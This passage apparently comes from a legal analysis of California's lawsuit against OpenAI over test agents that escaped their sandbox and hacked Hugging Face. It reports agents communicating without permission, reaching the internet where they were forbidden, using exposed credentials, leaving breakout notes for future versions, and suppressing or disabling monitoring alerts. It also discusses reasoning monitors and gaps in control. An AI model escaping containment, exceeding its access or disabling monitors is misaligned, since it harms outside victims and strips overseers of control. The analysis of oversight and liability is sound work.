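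The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring signs it had seen would suggest recklessness, while missing them may be only negligence, but unfair competition law does not require the state to choose between the two.

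Awareness could still affect the result. A court might require it for the nuisance claim, as the appeals court did in the lead-paint case. California judges can also consider how willful the misconduct was when setting civil penalties, which can reach $2,500 per violation.

The complaint's most useful allegation for a recklessness case is that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. If OpenAI made this admission in a letter, the state could offer it as the company's own statement. But the number alone does not show when the incidents happened, who heard about them or how serious they were. A "loss of control" could range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to another attack like the one in July.

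The state and OpenAI are also arguing about OpenAI's response to subpoenas. California announced a formal investigation in August and an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling.

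OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports. He also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). According to Boone, he was complaining that the suit blames one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it does not help OpenAI on the question of awareness, because if every major lab had identified the challenge, OpenAI had too, although Pusateri did not say when.

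### The evidence from before the attack

If the state had to prove that OpenAI was reckless as the *Model Penal Code* defines it, which its actual claims do not require, it would first have to choose a decision to criticise. The best candidate is probably the one to restart cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after OpenAI opened a security incident over a break-in on its own network. The relevant risk is that agents would leave a test and break into somebody else's computers.

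The table lists the main evidence up to that day. "Proved" means anyone can check the item in a public document. "Admitted" means OpenAI has said it happened, either in its August account or in the longer technical report it published with that account. These publications are strong evidence against the company, but they do not bind it as an admission in its court papers would. "Alleged" means the item depends on the state's complaint. One entry comes from the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), which announced concessions the state had obtained when OpenAI restructured.

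| Date | Evidence | Type | General or specific | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Altman calls superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Executive | General | Proved |
| About 2016 | OpenAI describes a game-playing agent that collects points instead of finishing its race | Published | General | Proved |
| Since about 2017 | OpenAI warns of cyberattacks that use AI | Published | General | Alleged |
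| May 2023 | Altman signs the statement on extinction | Executive | General | Proved |
| October 2025 | State announces concessions ensuring that safety "will be prioritized" | Published | General | Proved |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rates High for cybersecurity | Published | Partly specific | Proved |
| Before July 2026 | OpenAI assures the public that it tests models in secure, monitored environments | Published | Specific | Alleged |
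| Late May 2026 | A team sees an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Internal | Specific | Admitted |
| 27 June 2026 | Security staff trace suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and advise that it need not stop | Internal | Specific | Admitted |
| 5 July 2026 | Staff find that an intruder has administrator-level control of an internal service the agents use | Internal | Specific | Admitted |
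| 7 July 2026 | OpenAI restarts cybersecurity tests | Internal | Specific | Admitted |
| Unclear | OpenAI loses control of agents over 80 times in testing | Internal | Specific | Alleged |

Altman's warnings help the state little here because neither mentions a test environment or an attack on another company. The useful evidence is internal, and most of it is public only because OpenAI published it after the attack.

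The table omits most of the events in OpenAI's own timeline, which begins on 20 April. Many of them are agent actions that investigators reconstructed later, and a lawyer who read the timeline aloud could easily give jurors the impression that someone had been watching throughout. The table includes all three occasions on which OpenAI says its staff noticed something before the restart. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that one agent left notes for future versions about how to break out. The report is consistent with OpenAI's account, but it does not show that any employee read the notes at the time.

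Two of the omitted events could become important. On 13 and 26 May, agents used Hugging Face users' credentials, already exposed online, to reach the same platform they attacked in July. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking the second episode to the attack. Even if the two were unrelated, the episode could still have been a warning if an employee saw it when it happened. OpenAI does not say whether the team that noticed forbidden internet access in late May saw what the agents were using it for.

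### The state's argument for conscious disregard

By 7 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents communicate without permission and reach the internet from places where they should have had no access. They had also found a serious break-in on the company's own network. OpenAI then resumed testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The company's general warnings would help the state here, because a developer that had written about AI-powered cyberattacks for years could hardly claim not to understand what a hacking model might do online.

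The state would also challenge OpenAI's reason for taking the risk. OpenAI can justify turning off refusals, since it needed to know how capable the models were before deciding how to protect the public from them. It would have more trouble justifying leaving out its reasoning monitors, which read what a model writes to itself as it works and alert staff to dangerous plans. The monitors could have run without interfering with the tests, and OpenAI already used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. A jury could well decide that running a hacking test without them, days after a break-in, was a gross deviation from what a careful developer would do.

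OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The state should use that statement carefully, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the attack, partly by studying it, and the system it had in early July might have caught less. California's Evidence Code also prevents the state from using the improvements to prove culpable conduct. The state can still prove that OpenAI had monitors in July and ran these tests without them.

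### OpenAI's argument that it was at most careless

OpenAI would answer that it responded to every danger it understood. After the July break-in, it took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known routes and told the software's maker about the flaw. The agents later escaped through a different flaw that nobody had known about. If OpenAI's response to the break-in was reasonable, it has a defence under *Farmer*. The state would reply that OpenAI had repaired the software without dealing with the agents' behaviour, and that a model that had found one way out would probably look for another. Whether the response was reasonable depends on whether the people who chose it knew the agents were trying to escape.

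OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response of 5 July were unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication. Yet the technical report says that security staff had identified a message board on 27 June. The information apparently did not reach those leaders from the on-call staff in eight days. If so, a court that refuses to combine what different employees know would probably see poor communication, which is negligence.

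In its denial, OpenAI says that people had not yet understood the wider implications of the forbidden internet access and the message board. It does not say that those leaders were unaware of the access in late May. OpenAI's account may be true, and if so, it is close to the defence that *Farmer* allows to people who knew the facts but did not draw the inference. But the state would want to ask each leader what they had heard about the internet access, and when.

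OpenAI could also point out that the danger was new. It describes the attack as the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, and attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and agents that encouraged one another. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". People who believed that might honestly have thought an escape very unlikely. But the announcement came two weeks after the restart, when OpenAI had every reason to describe its precautions favourably. A message from early July expressing the same confidence would be much better evidence of that belief.

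OpenAI published two versions of its main concession on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says that they "should have". Plaintiffs will quote the second, which is close to an admission of negligence but does not help prove that anybody realised outsiders were in danger.

On the public evidence, OpenAI has the stronger argument here. The state could probably prove negligence, and it has enough evidence to justify looking for more. The closest thing to a deliberate choice came on 27 June, when staff who had connected the message board to a hacking test advised that the test need not stop. No public evidence shows that they expected harm outside OpenAI, and someone on call that day may not be senior enough for their awareness to count as the company's under the stricter rules.

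### After the first incident

Since 20 July, OpenAI's security team has known that agents in one of its tests broke into another company. OpenAI's leadership also learned of it almost immediately. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes Altman's public statement about "a significant security incident". In August the company called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. If its agents attack a hospital in January 2027, plaintiffs will not need a subpoena to prove that OpenAI knew this kind of attack could happen.

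They would still have to deal with the safeguards defence, for which OpenAI has a good deal of evidence. It paused some training, tightened the isolation of its tests and made monitoring compulsory when its stronger models use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the hospital attack succeeded despite these measures, a jury might conclude that OpenAI had taken the risk seriously and been unlucky.

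The same precautions could make a lapse much harder to excuse. Suppose that in January somebody exempted one test from monitoring to save time, and the agents in that test attacked the hospital. OpenAI could no longer say, as it could in July, that it had not realised its hacking tests needed the monitors, because it had adopted them in response to an earlier attack. The 30-minute rule would also leave better evidence than existed in July, because the alert records may show who received the warning, when, and what they did. For example, they might show that an engineer let a test run for three hours after a severe alert, which would be hard to justify.

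Later disclosures have already weakened the safeguards defence somewhat, and Boone notes that the state cites two of them. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. After October, OpenAI could not rely on the existence of monitors alone and would have to show that it had checked whether an agent could switch them off.

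If the state's figure of 80 is right, it matters mostly for this later period, since OpenAI evidently knew the figure when it gave it to the Attorney General's office. A defence lawyer might say that 80 is tiny beside the number of tests a large developer runs. Suppose that the 80 incidents came from 2 million test runs, a figure invented for this example. The chance that any single run leads to a loss of control is then:

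80 ÷ 2,000,000 = 1 in 25,000

At that rate, if OpenAI planned another 100,000 similar runs without better safeguards, it should expect about four more losses of control. Plaintiffs would therefore do better to look for whoever approved the whole programme, since someone who approved only a single run could honestly call the risk remote. They would also need to know how many of the 80 hurt anybody outside the company, because four agents opening forbidden web pages would not amount to a substantial risk of harm.

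The state says that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks "since the Hugging Face attack", including unauthorised access to foreign government health databases. The phrase refers to when the attacks were identified, so some may have happened earlier. Each attack counts towards OpenAI's awareness only from the day the company learned of it.

### The documents that would decide it

Several documents could settle whether the restart on 7 July was reckless. None of them appears to be public.

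- The messages of the team that noticed the forbidden internet access in late May. These would show whether the team saw agents using other people's Hugging Face credentials, and whom it told.
- The on-call record for 27 June, including the reason for letting the test continue. "The sandbox will hold" would help OpenAI. "We can't afford to lose the run" would help the state.
- The approval to restart the tests on 7 July and whatever the approvers had read. If the May and June reports were attached, OpenAI's account of what its leaders knew would be difficult to believe.
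- Any discussion of whether to run the reasoning monitors on these tests. It would be very damaging if someone had asked for them and a manager had refused because of the cost. If nobody had raised the question, that would look like negligence.
- The list of more than 80 losses of control, with dates, descriptions and the names of the people who heard about each one.
- The instructions that OpenAI gave the agents. Forlini points out that the company's report omits them. An order to stay inside the test environment would suggest that somebody had thought about an escape, though it would also count as a precaution.

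The state may not get all of this. OpenAI's technical report says its outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were retained to assist its lawyers, which gives the company a better claim to withhold their work than Capital One had for Mandiant's report. Its claim would be much weaker for records its staff made in May, June and early July, before anyone was preparing for a lawsuit. The independent investigators may have useful files too, but Wijk and colleagues covered only 26 June to 13 July and focused on the agents' behaviour, so their work probably reveals little about what the team saw in May.

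California's Evidence Code also forbids jurors from drawing any inference from a valid claim of privilege, so OpenAI's alleged refusal to answer the subpoenas fully is poor evidence that the missing documents are damaging. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs. That review could answer most of the open questions about who knew what, but if OpenAI's lawyers are running it to prepare a defence, the state may be less likely to obtain it than any other document.
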